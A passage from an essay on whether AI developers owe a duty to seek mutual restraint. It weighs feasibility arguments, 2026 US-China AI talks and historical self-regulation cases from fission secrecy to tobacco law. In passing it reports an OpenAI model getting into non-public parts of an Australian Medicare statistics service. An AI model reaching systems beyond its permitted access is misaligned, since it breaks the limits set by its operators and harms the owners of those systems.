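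METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its work at Anthropic, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. It still depends on them for access, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could lead to its losing some of that access later. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. AI companies could copy the Gujarat experiment by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose their evaluators. This would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, but only a law could guarantee their access.

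Openness carries a further risk, because hostile teams in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues could become more reckless when they know each other's capabilities. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could have that effect on Anthropic's competitors, even with the supporting evidence redacted. But Congress and the public needed that warning, and it could not have reached them without also reaching rivals.

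A developer should reveal whether it is keeping to a limit without revealing how capable its models are, where it can separate the two. Anthropic could let METR confirm the 14-day wait after each new model without disclosing anything about the model. It could offer to accept the more sensitive checks, such as the one on computing power that it cancelled, as soon as OpenAI or Google accepted the same checks.

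## Whether the duty survives when agreement looks out of reach

Anthropic could offer to trade inspections with its rivals and never get an answer. Many people expect any proposal for mutual restraint to end that way, and some conclude that a developer needn't bother making one. Their argument is short:

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can".
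2. The developers and their governments cannot reach an agreement on restraint.
3. So no developer has a duty to seek one.

The premises support only the conclusion that no developer has a duty to *secure* an agreement. A developer can seek one whenever it likes, by publishing terms, answering a rival's terms or lobbying Congress. To reach the third line, the argument needs a further premise, that nobody has a duty to attempt what is sure to fail. This premise is reasonable, but it applies only when failure is certain. Rescue workers needn't search a collapsed building that they know was empty, but they do search buildings where they will probably find nobody alive.

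### "They can't" and "they won't"

People who say the parties cannot agree usually have evidence only that they will not. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) accepts that inability cancels a duty but denies that unwillingness does. He defines a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, the heads of five laboratories can agree to limit the speed of AI development, because they would very probably reach an agreement if all five tried and none gave up, even if they first had to persuade Congress to make the agreement legal.

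A single developer can't secure an agreement on mutual restraint by itself, because the others may refuse however hard it tries. Estlund points out that a person might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack by luck but has no ability to do so. Similarly, a developer's efforts might end in an agreement, but it can't ensure that they will, so its duty can only be to seek one.

Estlund also imagines a man called Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Nobody would accept this excuse, and it gets no better if many other people give it too. A company that cannot bring itself to accept a lower profit is much like Bill, even if every other company is the same. In *Reply to Wiens* (2015), Estlund gives paying employees more than would maximise profit as an example of what justice might require. A chief executive who defied his investors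 might lose his job, and that risk should be weighed, but he could still defy them.

Wiens (2015) objects that, on Estlund's own definition of ability, a lack of motivation can excuse people who have made an honest effort to overcome it. Even if he is right, a company would have to make that effort before it could use the excuse.

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft constraints, such as economic pressures and existing institutions. Hard constraints make an outcome impossible, while soft constraints only make it less likely and can be changed. Nearly all obstacles to an AI agreement are soft constraints. Gilabert has argued elsewhere that people can have "dynamic" duties to change such constraints, so that what is out of reach now becomes possible later. A developer could fulfill such a duty by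 funding research into ways of checking a rival's chips.

### How much an attempt is worth

In the assurance game, each developer gains 6 when they move from mutual racing to mutual pacing. A proposal that raises the chance of agreement by 5 percentage points is therefore worth 5% of 6, or 0.3, to each developer, and a developer should make it if doing so reduces its payoff by less than that.

A proposal that raises the chance of agreement from 1% to 6% is worth as much as one that raises it from 50% to 55%. A 1% chance is therefore not in itself a reason against trying. Someone who objects would have to show that trying would hardly raise the chance. The figure of 6 also counts only the developer's own gain from agreement. If the public would gain 600, a proposal that raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth 0.6 to the public.

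But besides using money, a campaign for an ambitious treaty can make other AI laws harder to pass. Members of Congress have limited time for AI, and a company that uses up their goodwill on the treaty may have none left for a bill on testing. If that bill has a value of 2 and the campaign lowers its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.1.

Negotiations can also give people false reassurance. In 1928, the United States, France, Germany, Japan and eleven other countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war but provided no means of enforcement. Japan invaded Manchuria three years later. Critics have blamed the pact for making the democracies complacent, though Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued in *The Internationalists* (2017) that it helped make conquest illegal in the long run.

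Finally, a proposal that asks for too much can unite its opponents, as Amodei believes SB 1047 did. Suppose false reassurance adds another 0.1 to the downside and the backlash adds 0.15, bringing the total to 0.35. The proposal is then no longer worth making. A narrower proposal might be worth making, since it would provoke fewer people and use up less goodwill. These drawbacks are a good reason to choose proposals carefully, but they rarely justify making none.

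### Kant and Professor Procrastinate

Kant would have objected to making the duty depend on such a calculation. In *On the Common Saying* (1793), he replied to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that humanity would never make lasting moral progress. Kant held that he did not have to prove progress likely. His duty to work for it stood unless somebody proved it impossible. He added that past failure was no reason to give up even a technical aim such as balloon flight, let alone a moral one. (The first balloon passengers had gone up ten years earlier.)

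Kant applied this to war in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he criticised the "practical man" who claims to know in advance that people will never want what peace requires. His translator notes that Kant saw perpetual peace as something people could approach but not attain, so partial steps count even if the goal is never reached. Kleingeld writes in *Kant's theory of peace* that Kant wanted states to join a voluntary league. He thought a world republic was better in theory, but he knew states would refuse it, so he too adjusted his plan to what others would accept.

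Under Kant's standard, the duty almost always survives, because hardly anyone can prove that something will never happen. But the standard doesn't establish how much effort a very unlikely agreement deserves, so a developer still has to estimate the odds.

Philosophers called actualists would reply that people should act on what will in fact happen, not on what could. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student asks the professor for comments on a paper. If she agrees and writes them, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will write mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees and writes nothing, the student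 will get no job. She could write the comments, but if she agreed, she would put it off and never do it. Actualists conclude that she should decline. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do.

A pessimist about AI could similarly argue that a developer should not sign a treaty its rivals will break. This is sound advice, and possibilists can accept it too, because their view concerns what the professor herself could do, not what other people could do. But it doesn't settle whether the developer should *propose* a treaty. To decide that, an actualist has to compare what would happen if the developer proposed one with what would happen if it didn't. The fact that rivals are racing now, when nobody has made them a good offer, is weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

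The professor more closely resembles a developer that doubts it would keep its word. If a developer expects to break any pact as soon as its investors complain, an actualist would tell it not to sign. But as Estlund argues in *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his later book, the professor has a duty to decline only because she is going to fail in her original duty to agree and write. The developer is likewise at fault for its weakness and can't use it as an excuse. It could ask for a penalty that would make it keep its word, just as the professor could make herself read the paper by asking the student to sit in her office until she had finished.

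### Self-fulfilling pessimism

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose two developers in the assurance game are each 60% sure that the other will pace. Both pace, because pacing is the better choice when that confidence is above 57%. Then one company's chief executive tells an interviewer that no agreement could ever hold. The other company takes this as a hint that he plans to race, and its confidence falls to 50%. It starts racing, his company responds by racing too, and each gets 4 instead of 10. He will probably think this proves him right, even though his claim was false when he made it.

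Officials may not bother to approach China if AI companies assure them that it will refuse. President Kennedy made a similar point in his June 1963 speech on nuclear testing, when he called the idea that peace was impossible "a dangerous, defeatist belief".

Optimistic predictions are weak evidence that a developer seeks restraint, because a developer that planned to race would make them too. The duty also does not require anyone to lie about the odds. A developer can say that it thinks agreement is unlikely, explain the obstacles and state what it would sign. It should not claim that agreement is impossible when it is itself unwilling to agree.

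Amodei called a pause "infeasible" in an essay that also proposed a legal speed limit and supported talks with China. By Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's tests, he can only mean that a pause is very unlikely, and the head of a leading company makes it a little less likely by calling it infeasible. He also called a pause undesirable, which is a better reason not to seek one if he is right.

Connor Martin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry has a "collective fatalism", a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. Even if this is true, it does not settle when the technology will be invented, which is what pacing is about.

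### The obstacles in late 2026

People probably mention China most often as the obstacle. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not said whether it would accept and that the talks did not cover American chip export controls. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, listed mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the difficulties.

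The U.S. and Chinese governments reached an agreement within a week. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

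The hotline does not limit anything, and in November it was still only a plan. Bessent wanted the next talks to cover checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention such checks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Washington and Moscow did not limit their long-range missiles until nine years after setting up their own hotline.

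An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. This is plausible because satellites could be used to count missile silos but not to find out what AI is being trained in a data centre. However, some agreements are much easier to reach than others. ABC News reports that Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. China might well accept the ban even if it refused the speed limit.

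Developers can't sign treaties, but they know a good deal about AI incidents and could help define which ones the hotline should cover. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June. American developers could propose a rule on whether Washington should report such a case to Beijing and who should tell Australia.

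The White House has also changed its position. Trump signed the voluntary accord only 15 days after dismissing the fear of runaway AI. But he could still veto a statute, even after the Democrats take control of Congress. Zuckerberg's refusal to join a coordinated slowdown matters less than it seems. It can block a pact among all the leading companies, but a law would bind Meta whether he agreed or not.

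Investors are harder to win over. Martin noted that AI stocks fell after the September appeals and that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a sharp slowdown would hurt many people outside the industry. This is a good reason to slow down gradually and with warning. A law that bound every developer would at least stop investors from punishing one for being more careful than its rivals, though investors could still move their money out of AI.

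### What remains if refusal is almost certain

In late 2026, an American law or a narrow agreement with China had a real chance of being accepted, though a deep slowdown that included China was much more likely to be refused. When a proposal has almost no chance, a developer needn't spend much money or political capital on it, but some of the duty remains.

The developer should keep a conditional offer open. It should publish the limit it would accept, who else would have to accept it and how each could check the others, and update these terms as the technology changes. Hobbes thought people were bound to be willing even where acting was unsafe, and the offer puts that willingness into practice. Rivals who refuse today may change their minds after an accident or a change of leadership. If the chance of this is 1% each month, the chance that it happens within three years is about 30%.

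A developer also must not obstruct other people's efforts at restraint, and poor odds don't excuse doing so. A company that pays to defeat a bill evidently thinks the bill might pass, since it would otherwise have no reason to pay. The donors to Leading the Future, for example, can hardly have believed that strict state AI laws were out of reach.

Finally, the developer should prepare for an agreement. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to check a nuclear test ban, five years before their governments agreed on even a partial one. AI developers could test ways of verifying a limit, draft the text of an agreement and practise halting a large training run safely. Bessent's hotline went from proposal to agreement in less than a week, so a developer that starts preparing only when its rivals become willing may miss its chance.

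## Firms and scientists who sought binding rules on their own field

AI developers are not the first to ask for limits on their own work. Nuclear physicists did so in 1939 and biologists in 1974 and 2019. American producers of meat, refrigerant gases and cigarettes also came to support laws that bound them, usually for less idealistic reasons. The useful questions about each group are what it proposed, whether it limited its own activity in the meantime, what it stood to gain, how its competitors responded, and whether binding rules followed.

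### Physicists who tried to keep a secret

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, heard that uranium atoms could split. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark to share their results privately and publish nothing that could help Nazi Germany, but he did not ask anyone to slow their research.

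Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what happened from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" By March he had agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back its papers. A rival group in Washington and leading British physicists promised to cooperate. Szilard's plan also protected physicists' careers, because they could still submit papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first.

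Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot disliked secrecy and doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, he might struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. He also expected private copies of the papers to leak to Germany. His doubts about the others were reasonable. If ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is only 35%.

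The Americans had also presented their offer badly. Szilard wrote to Joliot in February that a cable might follow, but none came for two months. The cable finally came from another refugee with no post at Columbia, and Fermi had meanwhile written to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. A misleading press release then made it look as if Americans had already published the main result. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had proposed it.

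Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and the Columbia group released its papers too. The French article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. A single refusal had defeated the plan and helped start the German programme that Szilard feared.

Szilard tried again in February 1940, this time starting by withholding his own paper on how to build a reactor. He later persuaded a graduate student and a Princeton physicist to withhold theirs. The government would not act, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June, after two Berkeley scientists innocently published a step towards making plutonium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject. German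 troops were overrunning France by then, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

The agreement to withhold fission research had some value despite the delay in reaching it. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he kept the result secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to deuterium, which they could never get enough of. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped mentioning fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. Congress did not pass a comprehensive law on nuclear secrecy until 1946.

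### Two appeals from biologists

In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Three years later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), he and ten other American scientists asked biologists everywhere to voluntarily halt experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They would observe the halt themselves, and they asked the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, to write guidelines. They admitted that the danger was only potential.

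Historians know of no breach of the halt. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go on under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now opposed regulation. The institutes issued their guidelines in July 1976. These forbade the most dangerous experiments and required safer laboratories for riskier work.

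Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their federal funding, but companies that took no such funding were free to ignore them. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to bind everyone. Biologists had asked for rules and accepted the funding penalty, but many lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

The signatories gave up some experiments for seven months and gained considerable public trust. A few also had money at stake. In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg said in 1977 that the appeal had been right at the time but that he was no longer sure he would make the same choice. The institutes began loosening the guidelines in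 1978 because the feared accidents had not happened.

Berg also joined the 2019 appeal, in which eighteen researchers from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited babies. They were responding to the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had announced the previous November the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The signatories, who included two pioneers of the editing tool CRISPR, proposed a ban of about five years, according to Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*. In the text reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they asked countries to commit voluntarily and to keep the right to decide for themselves afterwards.

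The signatories gave up almost nothing, because laboratory research on embryos could continue and none of them was making edited babies. Some had a stake in companies that used CRISPR to treat people who were already ill, and another scandal might have hurt those companies.

Their colleagues were divided. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign and instead backed the work of national academies on common standards, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019). Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, who had worked in secret and ignored a clear consensus. The objection is weaker than it seems, because laws against fraud do not stop every fraudster either, but it does show that a moratorium without inspection or penalties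 adds little to a consensus.

No binding international agreement followed. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The United States already prevented its drug regulator from considering such treatments. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Germline genome editing* that neither a moratorium nor binding law was likely to work, and that scientists should build a consensus they could keep revising. By 2026 the consensus was under some strain. In June researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that this had alarmed other scientists. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that in September the start-up Origin Genomics was trying to show that the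 benefits of editing out disease now outweigh the risks.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is the best-known account of why companies join moral campaigners in asking for regulation. Its example is a law that closes liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the law because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other. Politicians can quote the Baptists when defending the law and privately enjoy the bootleggers' support.

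Such a law is easier to pass than one with only moral or only selfish backers. But the allies who agree on Sunday closing don't agree on every measure that would reduce Sunday drinking. The bootleggers would fight a police campaign against illegal sales, for example. A law's details are therefore better evidence of its backers' influence than its stated aim is.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later funded Leading the Future, applied Yandle's labels to AI in 2023 and cast executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers. Yandle's account leaves open whether the Baptists are right, and the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. An executive may fear a catastrophe and also notice that a small rival would find it harder to get a licence.

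### The meatpackers and the inspectors' wages

In 1906 Armour, Swift and the other big Chicago meatpackers sold a little under half of America's beef. Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) challenged the familiar story that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* forced them to accept federal inspection. He points out that European countries had banned American meat in the 1880s, and that the packers wanted a government stamp to win those customers back. Congress provided one in 1891, but many small packers escaped inspection, which the big ones resented as an unfair advantage.

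In the 1890s the big packers secretly sold meat that inspectors had condemned, according to Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt's investigators saw workers in Chicago shovel meat off filthy floors. Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, also found that the contents of cans were labeled as government-inspected, although inspectors had examined only the animals at slaughter.

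Senator Albert Beveridge then proposed much stricter inspection, with the packers paying for it. They fought his bill and helped their allies in the House write another. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers at the hearings, welcomed any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted small packers to face the same rules. Roosevelt preferred a fee of no more than eight cents an animal, because a later Congress could quietly ruin inspection by underfunding it. The law he signed on 30 June did not make the packers pay.

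Newman rejects Kolko's description of the packers as warm friends of regulation, since they liked the law only after they had changed it. He reports that the government declined to send inspectors to some small plants, which then had to stop selling across state lines. By the industry's count, the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Kolko, however, reports that the total number of packing companies rose by 52% between 1899 and 1909. Both counts could be right, because a packer that sold only within its own state did not need federal inspection.

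Newman's free-market outlook leads him to see self-interest almost everywhere, including among the settlement workers who complained about the filth. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, found that genuine health fears led to the rules on diseased cattle in the same period. The packers probably got both a useful law and an unfair advantage in 1906, as Yandle would have expected.

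### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's, though they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent a decade opposing new limits and cut back its search for substitutes.

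DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFC emissions. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a lawsuit was pushing its government towards further rules. A treaty would bind DuPont's foreign competitors too, and it would create a market for substitutes, which cost more to make and would not sell while CFCs were cheap. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe stressed this commercial motive in *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

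European producers such as Britain's ICI resisted deep cuts, and some Europeans suspected that DuPont had a substitute ready. European governments nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join, so a producer could gain little by moving to one of them.

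DuPont kept making CFCs throughout. In early March 1988 it told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping. Less than two weeks later a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out, which went well beyond the modest limit DuPont had asked for in 1986, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. The treaty worked so well largely because governments could tighten it without negotiating a new one.

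### Philip Morris and its rivals

Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, joined other tobacco companies in the 1990s in suing to stop the Food and Drug Administration from regulating them. They won in the Supreme Court in 2000. Around the same time, Philip Morris began asking Congress to give the agency the power to regulate tobacco. It then negotiated over a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group that usually opposed it.

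Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone read Philip Morris's internal documents for a 2005 study and found that the company hoped regulation would improve its image and make its business more predictable. It also had a competitive reason to support regulation, because advertising limits hurt smaller brands more than Marlboro, which smokers already knew, and requiring approval for new products protects those already on sale. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest companies, opposed the bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

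Philip Morris showed little restraint while it lobbied. In 2006 a federal judge found that it and other companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. Congress still passed the bill by large majorities, and President Barack Obama signed it on 22 June 2009. Reynolds, Lorillard and others, but not Philip Morris, sued two months later, and the courts upheld most of the law. The law let the agency regulate what goes into cigarettes and made the companies pay for this in proportion to their sales. It also forbade the agency to ban cigarettes altogether and left menthol, the most popular flavour, on the market. Many health groups accepted these terms because they thought the alternative was no law.

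### What the cases suggest

| Case | Proposal | Callers' own restraint | What they could gain | Competitors' answer | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Keep results secret | Delayed papers | Denying Germany a bomb | Joliot refused; US journals agreed in 1940 | Law in 1946 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Halt some experiments | Joined the halt | Trust, less outside control | Complied | For federally funded work, 1976 |
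| Gene-edited babies, 2019 | Moratorium of about five years | Gave up almost nothing | Protecting other uses of CRISPR | Divided | National laws, no treaty |
| Meat, 1906 | Inspection at public expense | Little | Exports, burdens on small rivals | Small packers complained | Law in 1906 |
| CFCs, 1986 | Worldwide limit | None until 1988 | A market for substitutes | European producers resisted | Treaty in 1987, later a ban |
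| Cigarettes, 2000s | Federal regulation | Little | Better image, secure market share | Main rivals opposed it | Law in 2009 |

The companies got laws without holding back first, so a pause is evidently not necessary to get a law. Pausing first seems to matter more when others are free to ignore the request. Berg and his colleagues could not punish anyone, and they would have found it hard to ask other biologists to give up experiments while still doing the same ones themselves. Szilard, likewise, could show Turner in 1940 a paper of his own that he had withheld. An AI developer can succeed in getting a statute without its rivals' goodwill, but if it wants them to join a voluntary slowdown, it is in much the same position as Berg and Szilard.

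The companies' self-interest helped all three laws pass and also shaped them. The packers avoided paying the inspectors' wages, and Philip Morris kept the right to sell cigarettes. DuPont's interests happened to fit the public's much better, because it could replace a harmful product with a more profitable one. AI developers have no such substitute, and a slower pace would affect nearly everything Anthropic or OpenAI sells, while DuPont risked 2% of its revenue.

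One refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan, because once anyone published a finding, everyone could read it. Reynolds's refusal did not defeat the tobacco law, because the law bound Reynolds too. An agreement to slow AI falls between these cases. If one laboratory refuses to slow down, the others still reduce some of the danger by doing so, but they will be tempted to speed up again. Congress could bind an American laboratory that refused, as it bound Reynolds, but not a Chinese one. For a Chinese laboratory, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are the more useful precedent. Countries in an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to those outside it, though America already restricts such sales to China and so has less left to withhold.

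The biologists of 1974 most resemble AI developers in that they acted on a danger nobody had yet demonstrated. But their field had few companies and one dominant funder that could enforce the rules by withholding grants. No funder has that power over AI developers. The tobacco and meat industries had strong commercial rivalries, as AI does, but their products changed slowly, so a law could take years to pass and still fit the product.

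Six famous cases are also weak evidence of how often such appeals succeed, because people remember the ones that changed something. Suppose 100 industries ask for binding rules on themselves and 10 get them. If historians write about five of the successes and five of the 90 failures, half of their cases will be successes, although the true rate is 10%. The letters and testimony are more useful than the number of successes because they record why people agreed or refused. Joliot's reasons for refusing, for instance, would be familiar to any developer that doubts its rivals will keep their word.

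## Whether calling for rules while racing is hypocritical

An AI developer that calls for limits on the pace of AI development while training ever stronger models invites accusations of hypocrisy, as Philip Morris did when it lobbied for a tobacco law while selling as many cigarettes as it could. Critics often accused Anthropic and OpenAI of this in the autumn of 2026. But people use "hypocrisy" to mean several different faults, and a company can have one without the others.

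The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with the professional ice hockey players of the time, most of whom wore no helmet even after one of them nearly died of a head injury. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he did it because the others did and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

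Suppose this player asks the league for a helmet rule and goes on playing bareheaded. His critics could accuse him of four things:

- Inconsistency, which means making demands or holding views that cannot all be satisfied. He would be inconsistent if he also said that the league must never tell players what to wear.
- Insincerity, which means asking for something one does not want or professing a belief one does not hold. He would be insincere if he hoped the league would refuse.
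- Lack of moral standing, the position from which a person may fittingly blame others or make demands of them. He would lack it if he sneered at his teammates for playing bareheaded.
- Misleading the public, which means giving people a false picture of the facts. He would do this if he let young fans believe that he always wore a helmet in practice.

As Schelling describes him, the player is guilty of none of these.

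### "Bind us all" and "I will not stop alone"

A player can consistently most want everyone to wear a helmet and still prefer that nobody wear one to being the only one who does. Similarly, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would rather both developers hold back than both race, and its worst outcome is holding back alone. It should vote for a rule that binds both, but it does better for itself by racing until the rule passes.

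Having consistent preferences is not much of a defence for racing, however. A player without a helmet mainly risks his own head, while a developer that races puts other people in danger.

The player's excuse also covers only what competition forces him to do, so it does not allow him to swing his stick at people's heads. Likewise, if a developer is level with rivals that gain two points a month on some measure of capability, it has to gain two points a month to keep its place. If it gains four, the fear of falling behind explains only half of its speed.

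Once a rule exists, a developer can no longer use the lack of one as an excuse. When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, it exempted players who already had contracts, and the last player without a helmet didn't retire until 1997. A veteran who had campaigned for the rule and then used the exemption would have had to explain why he still played without a helmet. A developer that calls for rules may object to a particular bill's wording, but if it objects to every bill, it probably never wanted a rule.

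The player could also wear a helmet in practice, where it gives his opponents no advantage. Similarly, a developer that refuses precautions that would give its rivals no advantage cannot blame those rivals for its refusal.

### Who may blame whom

Philosophers disagree about how people lose the standing to blame. R. Jay Wallace argues in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that anyone who blames others takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct too. Hypocrites break this commitment by protecting themselves from the criticism they direct at others, as if their own feelings mattered more. In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), Patrick Todd holds that people lose standing when they are not really committed to the values they appeal to. A developer that criticises itself as harshly as its rivals but changes nothing might satisfy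 Wallace, though Todd would probably question its commitment to the values it cites.

G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay on who may condemn terrorists, describes another way to lose the standing to criticize. The accused can silence a critic without denying that the act was wrong, by replying either "you do the same" or "you helped to bring this about". The second reply is awkward for a leading AI developer. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a rival that Anthropic accused of recklessness could answer that it was only trying to keep up.

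But proposing a rule for everyone is different from blaming anyone. A person who speeds is in no position to condemn a neighbour for it, but can reasonably ask the council for a speed limit on the street where they both live. In his September essay, Amodei mostly proposed rules rather than blaming his rivals. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own. He did ask governments to require embedded evaluators at rival companies, but he had accepted them for Anthropic first.

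Cohen had earlier discussed a case closer to that of the racing developer. *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000) is about wealthy people who believe in equality but keep their money. They often say that equality is the state's job, and that anything they gave away would be too little to matter. Cohen took these excuses seriously but thought many of them weak. A gift that leaves society as unequal as before can still change the life of the family that receives it. Similarly, a developer that keeps its own agents from breaking into other people's computers helps the owners of those computers, whatever its rivals do.

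Jessica Isserow and Colin Klein suggest in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017) that hypocrites are people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority, the status that makes others care about their approval and disapproval. The most familiar way to do this is to say one thing and do another. On this account, hypocrisy is a practical problem for a developer with a duty to seek restraint, because the rivals and lawmakers the developer has to persuade may no longer care what it thinks.

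### Why people dislike hypocrites

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested the idea that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. They thought that when someone condemns an act, listeners infer that the speaker does not commit it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation by misleading them.

In the first of five online studies, 619 people read stories about wrongs such as cheating in an exam or taking drugs to run faster. If a character had condemned the wrong, participants who knew nothing about the character's own conduct trusted the character more and thought them less likely to commit it. The second study found that condemning an act, such as downloading music illegally, was a more convincing sign that a person didn't do it than saying "I don't do that". In the third, participants thought worse of a downloader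 who had condemned downloading than of one who had simply lied about doing it.

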